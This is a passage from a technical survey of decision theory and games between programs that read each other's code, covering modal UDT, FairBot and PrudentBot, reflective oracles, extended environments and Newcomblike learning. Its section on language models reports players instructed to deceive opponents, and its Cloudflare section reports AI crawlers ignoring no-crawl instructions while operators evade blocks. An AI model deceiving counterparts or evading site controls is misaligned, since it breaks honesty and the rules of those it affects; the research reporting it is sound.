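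With this axiom, the agent can prove "if I go right, I get gold", because fairness means that it would get the same outcome as the program that always goes right. It also can't stop early by proving that some action leads to an outcome better than any the problem allows. If it proved this, it would take that action and, since all its axioms are true, get that outcome, which is impossible. The agent therefore goes right and gets gold. Adding the axiom doesn't change $B$, which is the action of the weaker version of modal UDT without it.

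The theorem is less impressive than it sounds because the added axiom contains the answer. Christiano suggested a stronger form, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives the proof. In any provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival if it can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. For example, if the rival goes right and gets gold, the agent can prove that it would also get gold by going right. It will find this proof unless it first finds a way to do at least as well. The agent therefore needs only the row of the table for the rival's action.

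Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the agent doesn't need an axiom tailored to the problem. They use a series of increasingly strong consistency statements, the weakest of which is that PA is consistent, or $\neg\Box\bot$. The next, $\neg\Box\Box\bot$, is that PA can't prove its own inconsistency, and each further statement adds another box. Any statement in provability logic that has no variables can be proved or disproved from PA together with a strong enough axiom in this series. That includes every row of the table for a problem of this kind.

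Adding the weakest of these axioms, that PA is consistent, is enough for modal UDT to go right and get gold in the evil problem above. But this stronger version has its own evil problem, which requires an even stronger axiom. For every provably fair problem, all sufficiently strong versions of modal UDT are optimal, but no single version is optimal in every such problem.

### Better choices or longer computation

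Christiano doubts that the rival in an evil problem makes better choices. A rival that reasons its way to the right answer must work out what UDT does and then take a further step. Its better result isn't surprising, because it has to think for longer than the UDT agent. Similarly, a UDT agent with ten years to think can't be expected to match every causal agent with eleven. The UDT agent can do equally well if somebody tells it what the rival decided.

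This fits the results on consistency axioms, since a stronger version of modal UDT solves the problem that defeats a weaker one. It doesn't fit the program that always goes right, which does no reasoning. That program does well here because its fixed answer happens to be correct, and it would get only silver in a problem built against a theory that goes right.

Whether the same explanation works for Skalse's problem depends on what counts as theory X. Suppose X is a program that has ten years of computing time and takes the transparent box. The organiser therefore puts \$2,000 in the opaque box. A player who had an eleventh year but otherwise reasoned in the same way could find out what the ten-year program does and take the opaque box, so the original program loses only because it had less time.

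But the organiser might instead consider what X permits for players with exactly this player's time and information. If the player gets another year to think, the organiser's rule then uses what X permits with that extra year. If the extra thought led X to permit the opaque box, that box would be empty, so no amount of thinking can get a follower of X more than \$1,000. If X permits only the transparent box, a rival that always takes the opaque one gets \$2,000 with no computation, so in this case a lack of computing time doesn't explain the difference.

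Christiano found a similar objection to the idea that a UDT agent only needs to hear what its rival decided to do as well as the rival. In this variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts \$1 million in the opaque box if a UDT agent would take only that box after hearing that a causal agent takes both. The UDT agent hears that the causal agent takes both and takes only the opaque box, because otherwise that box would be empty. It gets \$1 million and the causal agent gets \$1,001,000.

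The stronger theorem still holds, because it requires the UDT agent to be able to prove both what the rival does and what the rival gets. In this problem, no true axiom could supply that proof. If the UDT agent could prove that the causal agent got \$1,001,000 by taking both boxes, it would take both boxes too. The opaque box would then be empty, and the causal agent would get only \$1,000. The UDT agent is at a disadvantage because the contents of the box depend on its choice, not its rival's.

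### A problem that isn't provably fair

Modal UDT can also fail in a problem that wasn't built by reversing its choice. The agent can again go left or right, but there is now a third and worst outcome, bronze. Going right always gives silver. Going left gives bronze if PA can prove that the agent doesn't go left, and gold otherwise.

PA doesn't prove false statements about what agents do, so any agent that goes left gets gold, but Modal UDT goes right. Using Löb's theorem, it can prove "if I go left, then PA proves that I don't", and therefore "if I go left, I get bronze". This last statement is true only because the agent doesn't go left, since an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. For each action, the agent can prove exactly one outcome, so it has no sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

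Adding the axiom that PA is consistent solves this case too, but Fallenstein notes that one could construct a similar problem for each stronger set of axioms. The optimality theorem doesn't apply, because the problem isn't provably fair. Every agent that goes left gets gold, but PA can't prove this because it can't prove its own consistency. When outcomes depend on what can be proved about an agent, optimality may be impossible whatever axioms one adds. For one pair of such problems, no modal decision theory can solve both.

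## Games between programs that read each other's code

Environments that depend on what can be proved in arithmetic about an agent arise whenever two programs read each other's code before playing a game, so they are less contrived than they may seem. Each program is the other's environment, and it can respond to how its opponent is written as well as to what its opponent does.

The usual test case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

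| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

### Cooperating with exact copies

In a 2004 paper, Moshe Tennenholtz had each player submit a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as in the ordinary game. Another equilibrium consists of two copies of a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 2, and a player who submits any other program faces a defector and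 gets at most 1.

This kind of cooperation is fragile because, as Critch points out, adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, credit the same idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. McAfee stated the program as a logical formula and Howard wrote it in BASIC, so the two versions would defect against each other.

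A list of acceptable opponents helps only with programs that the programmer anticipated. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Since PA doesn't prove false statements about what programs do, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

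Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one might expect both of their searches to fail, since each seems to depend on the other committing first. Critch has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

To see why, suppose the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. Let $A$ be the statement that the first cooperates and $B$ the statement that the second does. If $A$ is provable, then $B$ is true, because the second FairBot will find the proof. Likewise, if $B$ is provable, then $A$ is true. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would also give a proof of each statement, so both would be true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if '$A$ and $B$' is provable, then $A$ and $B$ are true". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "$A$ and $B$", and both searches succeed.

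FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

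A second program, PrudentBot, adds another test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The second test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

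The test against a third program is necessary. Suppose a program's move depends only on what PA can prove about how its opponent treats it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with the program, so the program must make the same move against both and cooperate with CooperateBot too.

### Limits on the length of proofs

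No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch's version of FairBot stops after checking all proofs of up to $k$ characters. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even when the programs and limits differ. These programs are still impractical, because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives $10^{2000}$ texts of 1,000 characters to check.

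*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when Critch's FairBot plays against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates. Two copies of the mirror image both defect when they play each other, so the outcome depends on which action requires a proof.

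The length limit also creates a new difficulty, because a proof that a search failed can be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a diagonal construction. A program searches for a proof of up to $k$ characters that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. Finding such a proof would make its conclusion false, so the search fails and the program defects. If PA could prove within $k$ characters that the search fails, and hence that the program defects, the program would have found that proof. The outcomes of some matches therefore depend on an open question about how long such proofs have to be.

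They also computed how eight programs would fare against one another, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They verified the outcomes in Lean, a proof-checking language, except for two pairings that depend on the open question. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one, everyone cooperates and earns 2, and in another, everyone defects and earns 0. The third is a mixture of three programs that earns 1.5 on average, with mutual cooperation in 11 of every 18 games. Critch's FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

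In simulated evolution, where programs that earn more become more common, every randomly drawn starting population reached full cooperation when proofs of failure were too long to find. About 96% did when the proofs were short enough to find. This is good evidence for FairBot in that population, but another set of opponents could favour a different program.

### No program is best against every opponent

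For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. The other programs can earn 3 by defecting against this opponent, while X gets at most 1.

One could dismiss this opponent because it responds to X's code, much like a predictor that leaves a box empty for followers of one decision theory. But Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which responds only to behaviour. TrollBot cooperates with a program if PA can prove that the program would cooperate with DefectBot. Using Critch's payoffs, several programs would earn:

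| Program | Against DefectBot | Against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot or PrudentBot | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 2 |
| Cooperates only with DefectBot | 0 | 3 |

To earn more than 1 from TrollBot, a program must provably cooperate with DefectBot, which earns it 0 against DefectBot instead of 1. So no program can do best against both. If a fraction $p$ of opponents are TrollBots and the rest are DefectBots, PrudentBot averages 1 and the last program in the table averages $3p$, so PrudentBot does better only if fewer than a third of the opponents are TrollBots.

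Playing against TrollBot is not a fair problem in the earlier sense. PrudentBot and the last program both defect against TrollBot, but PrudentBot gets 1 and the last program gets 3 because they would treat DefectBot differently.

Barasz and colleagues prove a more general result about modal agents, which act only on what PA, or PA with added consistency axioms, can prove about their opponent's behaviour. If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is a modal opponent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another that does the reverse. In each case, the agent the opponent cooperates with earns at least 2 and the other earns at most 1, so neither agent dominates the other. Leike and Hutter's buddy environments likewise prevent one policy from dominating another.

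Even whether a program can be exploited depends on which opponents are allowed. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. It treats every modal agent exactly as FairBot does, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code exploits JustBot every time, scoring 3.

Modal agents also have limited predictive power. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants whose cooperation depends on increasingly strong consistency axioms. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot, then no variant beyond some point in the series reaches mutual cooperation with it.

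They nevertheless consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they don't have a formal version of this argument. TrollBot applies the same kind of test as PrudentBot with the opposite requirement, which makes it less strange than it looks. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, and TrollBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot, so no program can get cooperation from both.

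### Two universes that demand opposite proofs

Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, reduced this kind of conflict to a pair of one-player problems in which the agent either takes action $a$ or doesn't. The first problem gives a good outcome if Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent takes $a$, and the second does if it can prove that the agent doesn't. An agent that always takes $a$ succeeds in the first problem and one that never takes it succeeds in the second, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both.

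If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement. A modal decision theory gets information about its problem only by checking whether certain statements are provable, so every check would succeed in both universes, and the theory would act the same way in each. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory acts the same way in both universes.

If the theory succeeded in both universes, PA could prove that the theory takes $a$ in the first and doesn't take it in the second, and therefore that the actions differ. The two results together would let PA prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so the theory must fail in at least one universe.

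A modal theory may take the right action in both universes, but PA can't prove that it does, and these universes reward only provable actions. Adding consistency axioms helped modal UDT in fair problems but doesn't help here, because if PA were inconsistent, any system that adds axioms to PA would also prove everything.

The result doesn't cover all programs. A program could compare the text of its problem with a stored copy of the first universe and take $a$ if and only if they match. PA can prove what this program does in each case, so the program succeeds in both. It isn't modal because, like Tennenholtz's program that recognises its own code, it responds to how the problem is written.

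### Opponents that see only part of the code

Programs don't always have full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can make its program take any action without changing what the opponent sees, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. In their eight-program population, giving programs more information about each other generally increased cooperation.

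Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a continuous version in which each player adjusts numerical parameters that can affect both players' actions. They derive how strongly the players must influence each other before selfish step-by-step improvement favours cooperation. With Critch's payoffs, raising one's own probability of cooperating lowers one's payoff by 1 per unit, while a rise in the other player's probability increases it by 2 per unit. A selfish player therefore moves towards cooperation if each adjustment raises the other player's probability by more than half as much as the player's own.

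### Learning about equally powerful agents

Agents that can't read each other's code may still learn from repeated play. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the others if its prior meets the grain-of-truth condition, but this condition is hard to meet when the other agents are as powerful as it is.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) discusses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players consider only policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about such policies is also a policy of this kind. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a policy that neither of them considered. Adding that policy to the ones they consider changes the best response again.

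Leike and colleagues avoid this circularity with a reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee later used for AIQI. Programs can query the oracle to find out whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. An oracle that always answered yes, or always answered no, would be wrong. But if it answers yes with probability one half, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer. The diagonal construction therefore fails against the oracle. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but a computer can produce approximations that converge to the answers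 of at least one such oracle.

Leike and colleagues use this device to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) correct and complete the theory for games whose rules the players know. They prove that Bayesian players who play such a game repeatedly end up close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy.

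Matching pennies shows why this is surprising. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. A predictable player can lose every round, so both have to randomise. But a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless its two actions have exactly equal value. An earlier impossibility theorem by Foster and Young relied on such ties being extremely rare when small random amounts are added to the rewards. Wyeth and colleagues' class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards, and the oracle can make the two actions' values exactly equal.

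If the players don't know the rules, Bayesian learning can fail. Leike and colleagues give the players dogmatic priors under which the first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but each expects to get nothing if it does. Thompson sampling avoids this because it explores enough that each player's probability of playing nearly a best response approaches 1.

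These results require all players to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the small Prisoner's Dilemma example, the two learners may settle into defecting forever.

As an alternative to the reflective oracle, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, construct a universal predictor that can predict worlds whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical agents can then cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without reading each other's code. A universal prior supports this reasoning because it favors worlds with short descriptions, and two copies of one program have a shorter description than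 two unrelated programs.

This is evidential decision theory, so a causal decision theorist would make the same objection as in Newcomb's problem. The guarantee is also modest, because each agent's policy is nearly the best in the long run only according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong unless further conditions hold.

### Language models that write the programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can play such games. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names. Its accuracy was still 84% after they scrambled all the names in the code.

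Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs for two players. In each of ten stages, each player saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then submitted a program that played ten rounds of a game. They told some players only to maximise their score, told others to do so without deception or exploitation, and let a third group deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

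The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and often resembled tit-for-tat. They could respond to earlier moves, which is impossible in a single-round game, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models would find program equilibria like Tennenholtz's.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate evolution among the three types of player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the opponent takes coins of their colour, the type that only maximised its score took over from every starting mixture.

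## Environments that run a copy of the agent

An extended environment holds a copy of the agent, runs the copy through situations that the agent itself may never meet, and bases rewards on the result. The agent cannot examine the environment in return, whereas two programs that read each other's code can each examine the other. Alexander and colleagues published a library of extended environments, so there is an experimental answer to how well ordinary learning algorithms perform in them.

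Existing agents can run unchanged in an extended environment, because they still receive only observations and rewards. A designer couldn't get the same effect by letting the agent try one path, rewinding the environment and sending the agent down another, because the agent would remember the first path.

The 2022 version of the paper adapts Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence to these environments. It keeps the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ but sums over all computable extended environments with suitably bounded rewards. Alexander and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of self-reflection. They compare an extended environment to a game whose rules depend on what is in a box. A sensible player looks in the box if there is no penalty for looking. In an extended environment the rules depend on the player, so the player has the same reason to examine itself.

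The new score can differ between agents whose universal intelligence is equal on every reference machine, such as the two agents that always choose action $a$ but would act differently from each other if they had just chosen $b$. These two get different scores if the reference machine gives nearly all the weight to the extended environment that distinguishes them.

One environment in the library rewards agents for ignoring rewards. After each action, it runs the copy on the same history with every past reward changed to 0. The agent gets 1 if the copy would have taken the same action and −1 otherwise. The code specifies exactly what counts as ignoring rewards. The phrase alone is ambiguous and seems paradoxical, because an agent might work out the rule and start ignoring its rewards in order to be rewarded. Two other environments in the library implement other readings. A program that always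 takes the same action gets the maximum reward in this environment without reflecting on anything. Partly for this reason, the library pairs each environment with one that reverses the sign of every reward, so that agents that ignore their surroundings score 0 overall.

### The Tempting Button

In another environment, the Tempting Button, the agent goes from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. In those rooms, pressing the button earns 1 and not pressing it earns −1. In the other rooms, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history, but with a button in the current room, and gives the agent −1 if the copy presses the button and 1 if it doesn't.

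Pressing a button brings an immediate reward and has no later cost. But the average rewards per turn are

$$\text{always press: } 0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5 \qquad\quad \text{never press: } -0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5$$

and an agent that presses with probability $p$ averages $0.5 - p$. The best policy depends on how common buttons are. If more than half of the rooms had one, it would be better to press them all.

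An agent that pressed the real buttons and refused the simulated ones would earn 1 every turn, but nothing in the copy's history shows that its button is simulated. An agent could tell the difference only if it knew in advance which rooms have buttons, for example from the formula that generates the pseudo-random sequence of rooms.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action after each observation. DQN replaces the table with a neural network, while A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The last column gives the pressing rate that would produce the same average if the agent and its copy press equally often.

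| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Equivalent pressing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

An agent that tossed a coin in front of each button would average 0, so all four did worse than chance.

A Q-learner soon presses the button almost every time it sees one, because pressing always earns 2 more than not pressing. In rooms without a button, every action earns the same reward. That reward gets worse as the learner presses more often, but its table records this only as a low expected reward after seeing no button. Experimenting doesn't reveal the cause either. If the learner leaves one button alone, it loses the reward for that room, and it still gets −1 in the next room without a button because its general tendency to press has hardly changed. The copy may update its own table after a simulated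 press, but the real learner's table stays the same.

Someone who read the whole record could notice that empty rooms became more unpleasant as pressing became more common, but none of these algorithms looks for a connection between its own policy and its rewards. All four are older methods that started with no knowledge of the world and learned only from rewards, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current language model would do, especially one that had read the rules.

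### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues propose adding what they call a reality check to an agent, which could improve its results in many extended environments. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action in its history. It acts as usual unless it finds an action it wouldn't have taken, in which case it repeats its first action from then on.

The check never fails for the real agent, because its history consists of actions it did take. The modified agent therefore behaves exactly like the original in every ordinary environment. Only the copy can freeze, which can happen when the environment runs it on a history that couldn't have happened.

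This helps in the environment that rewards agents for ignoring rewards. Suppose a Q-learner has tried two actions and now prefers the second because it earned more. The environment runs its copy of the agent on a history with the same actions but no rewards. Without those rewards, the Q-learner would at some point have acted differently, so the check fails and the copy goes back to the first action. The check will keep failing, so from then on the environment rewards the first action and punishes all others, which an ordinary Q-learner can easily learn.

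The reality check doesn't help with the Tempting Button. The environment changes only the latest observation, and the agent really took every action in the copy's history, so the copy passes the check and presses the button as before.

To measure the effect more broadly, Alexander and colleagues ran six agents, with and without the check, on 25 extended environments and their opposites. Each run again lasted 100,000 steps, with five seeds. They altered the learning algorithms so that two copies with the same training would act alike, because otherwise the copy's actions wouldn't show what the agent would have done. The agent named "Simple" takes the first action that has never led to punishment after the current observation.

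| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

All four standard algorithms improved, PPO by far the most. But the crude "Simple" agent did better than any of them, which Alexander and colleagues attribute to the library's lack of sophistication. A test that this agent wins is probably not a good measure of self-reflection.

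They therefore also tried a harder task, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the agent has two joysticks that move the cart in the same way, and it is penalized if it uses a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been 0. DQN and PPO each played 10,000 episodes with each of ten seeds. The reality check improved both considerably.

Alexander and colleagues conjecture that the check would raise the average score of most agents designed for ordinary environments. Exceptions are easy to construct, such as an environment that punishes any agent whose copy freezes in an impossible history. They consider such environments contrived and expect them to have little weight on a natural reference machine, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what makes a machine natural. The check also helps indirectly, by making the copy's behaviour so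 simple that the agent can do well without understanding that there is a copy.

### Policies on which a learner can settle

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments in which rewards depend on the agent's current probability of choosing each action. Such an environment can depend on the agent's policy without running it on invented histories.

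In one example, a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same every day. The car has fewer accidents on careful days, and the extra travel time seems worth it. But if the manufacturer then makes all its cars careful, other drivers find out and begin to cut in front of them. Journeys take much longer than they did on careful days in the experiment, and some of the gain in safety disappears. The manufacturer had to choose a policy, but the experiment only compared two actions under a single mixed policy.

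Their version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5, so the expected rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 10p \qquad\quad \text{both boxes: } 10p + 5 \qquad\quad \text{whole policy: } 5 + 5p$$

Whatever $p$ is, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. It therefore takes both boxes increasingly often, and its average earnings fall towards 5, although always taking one box would earn 10.

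Aryal and colleagues argue that neither causal nor evidential decision theory captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. What a learner comes to choose depends on the details of that structure. If the predictor forecasts each individual choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, then Newcomb's problem can be written as an ordinary environment. The opaque box is usually full when the agent takes one box and usually empty when it takes both, so the same learner comes to prefer taking one. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, because a program can behave almost randomly while anyone who has its code can still predict the odds of each choice.

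A general theorem covers learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy settles down and its estimates then become accurate, every action the final policy still uses must be at least as good as any alternative, given the rewards that policy produces. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

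The theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action. If it stops trying some of them, it may settle on any single action, because it no longer has accurate estimates of the others. A learner that gave up on taking both boxes after some early bad luck could take one box forever and earn 10, which could leave it better off than if it had kept exploring.

A ratifiable policy can earn far less than the best policy. In another of their examples, the first of two actions always earns 1 more than the second, but both carry a penalty of $100(p - 1/2)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the first. The best policy has $p = 0.505$ and earns about 0.5 on average. The only ratifiable policy is to take the first action every time, which earns −24.

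### Learners that never settle

If the rewards vary continuously with the policy's probabilities, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller, and the traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy.

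An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner can't settle on this policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate except a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, so it always strongly favours one city. Death usually goes there too, which lowers the learner's estimate for that city until it switches to the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it averages only about 0.2. Even if it spends half its days in each city, it does much worse than the coin-tosser because its choice on any given day is predictable.

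A softmax learner can do better, because it gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities. Over time, the learner lowers a setting called the temperature, which makes it favour the higher estimate more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested such a learner on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. The best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, is again the only ratifiable one. The learner reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, but often failed when it fell faster.

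Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. Close to that policy, any action that becomes slightly more likely also becomes more rewarding, which pushes the learner away from the policy. Further out, each action's reward is the probability of the next action in a cycle, so favouring one action makes a different one more attractive. They prove that a softmax learner in this problem almost surely never settles on any policy.

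Bell and colleagues also suspect that some learners never settle on how often they take each action. Their example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always uses the same probabilities as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the learner has mostly played rock, paper looks best, and once it has played paper for long enough, scissors looks best. In five runs, an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner went round this cycle in longer and longer phases, though they haven't proved that this continues forever. The phases lengthen because each estimate averages all past rounds, so it takes more new evidence to change as the record grows.

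Failing to settle does little harm in this game. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three moves equally often, which averages −3. A learner that plays one move 99% of the time usually draws with its opponent and averages about −0.09, even though it keeps changing which move it plays most.

A learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In the Tempting Button, it could press every button for a thousand turns, then none for the next thousand, and find that the second policy earned more. Bell and colleagues mention existing work on learning such estimates but consider it an open question whether the approach is practical. One difficulty is that even with only 20 observations and two actions, there are about a million deterministic policies that respond only to the latest observation.

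### Websites that respond to AI agents

Few real environments run a copy of the agent, but some respond to information about how similar agents behave. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, describes one in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). In March 2025 it was receiving more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Some crawlers ignored instructions not to crawl, and blocking them alerted their operators, who then changed their methods.

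Cloudflare therefore offered website owners a feature that uses hidden links on their sites to lead suspected crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages. The pages are factual but unrelated to the site, so the crawler wastes time and computing power on them. Human visitors and verified crawlers see the site as usual.

Much of this fits the ordinary model, in which an environment responds to what the agent has done. But Cloudflare also records which visitors follow the hidden links and uses the data to recognise similar crawlers. If an operator runs a thousand copies of one crawler, a copy may be sent into the maze on its first visit to a site because of what other copies did elsewhere. This resembles Newcomb's problem, since the site has acted on a forecast of the copy's behaviour, made by watching other copies instead of simulating it.

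Such forecasts can be wrong. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that websites sometimes mistake AI agents for scrapers, which copy content in bulk. A website may then turn away an agent that is running an errand for one person.

Website owners can now set separate rules for crawlers that serve search engines, act as agents or collect training data, according to Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules*. A bot with several purposes is classified under each of them, so a rule about training data can apply to a visit made for a search engine if the same bot collects training data on other visits.

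## What to aim an AI system at when no agent is best

Designers must choose an agent's target before they know which websites, predictors or traps it will meet. One plan is to describe an ideal agent first, then build practical systems that approximate it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out this plan for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe.

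Soares and Fallenstein take computer chess as their model. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can finish that search, but Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to trust a practical chess program without understanding what it approximates.

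The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so "the best move" has a definite meaning. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that "the best agent for goal U" doesn't have a definite meaning yet. Somebody still has to specify which worlds are possible, how likely each is, and how to score an agent in them. Even "take the best available action" leaves open which actions are available and what would happen if the agent took each one.

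### One goal, opposite recommendations

Suppose a robot looks after an orchard, and its goal U is the share of trees alive in ten years. If it does nothing, 60% will survive. It could instead release a fungus that saves every tree in one possible world and kills every tree in another. The robot can't test the fungus first, and nobody can remove it afterwards. If $q$ is the probability that the fungus is protective, releasing it gives an expected U of $q$, so the robot should release it when $q$ is above 0.6.

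The robot weights the two worlds by simplicity. On one reference machine, the protective world's program is one bit shorter than the deadly world's, so $q = 2/3$ and the robot releases the fungus. On another machine, the protective world's program is one bit longer, so $q = 1/3$ and the robot leaves the orchard alone. Both choices are optimal for U. A dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI follow almost any policy, is an extreme case of this dependence on the reference machine.

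Two more answers don't require a prior. To minimise worst-case regret, the robot should release the fungus with probability 0.4, which makes its expected regret 0.24 in both worlds. To make the worst-case result as good as possible, it should never release the fungus.

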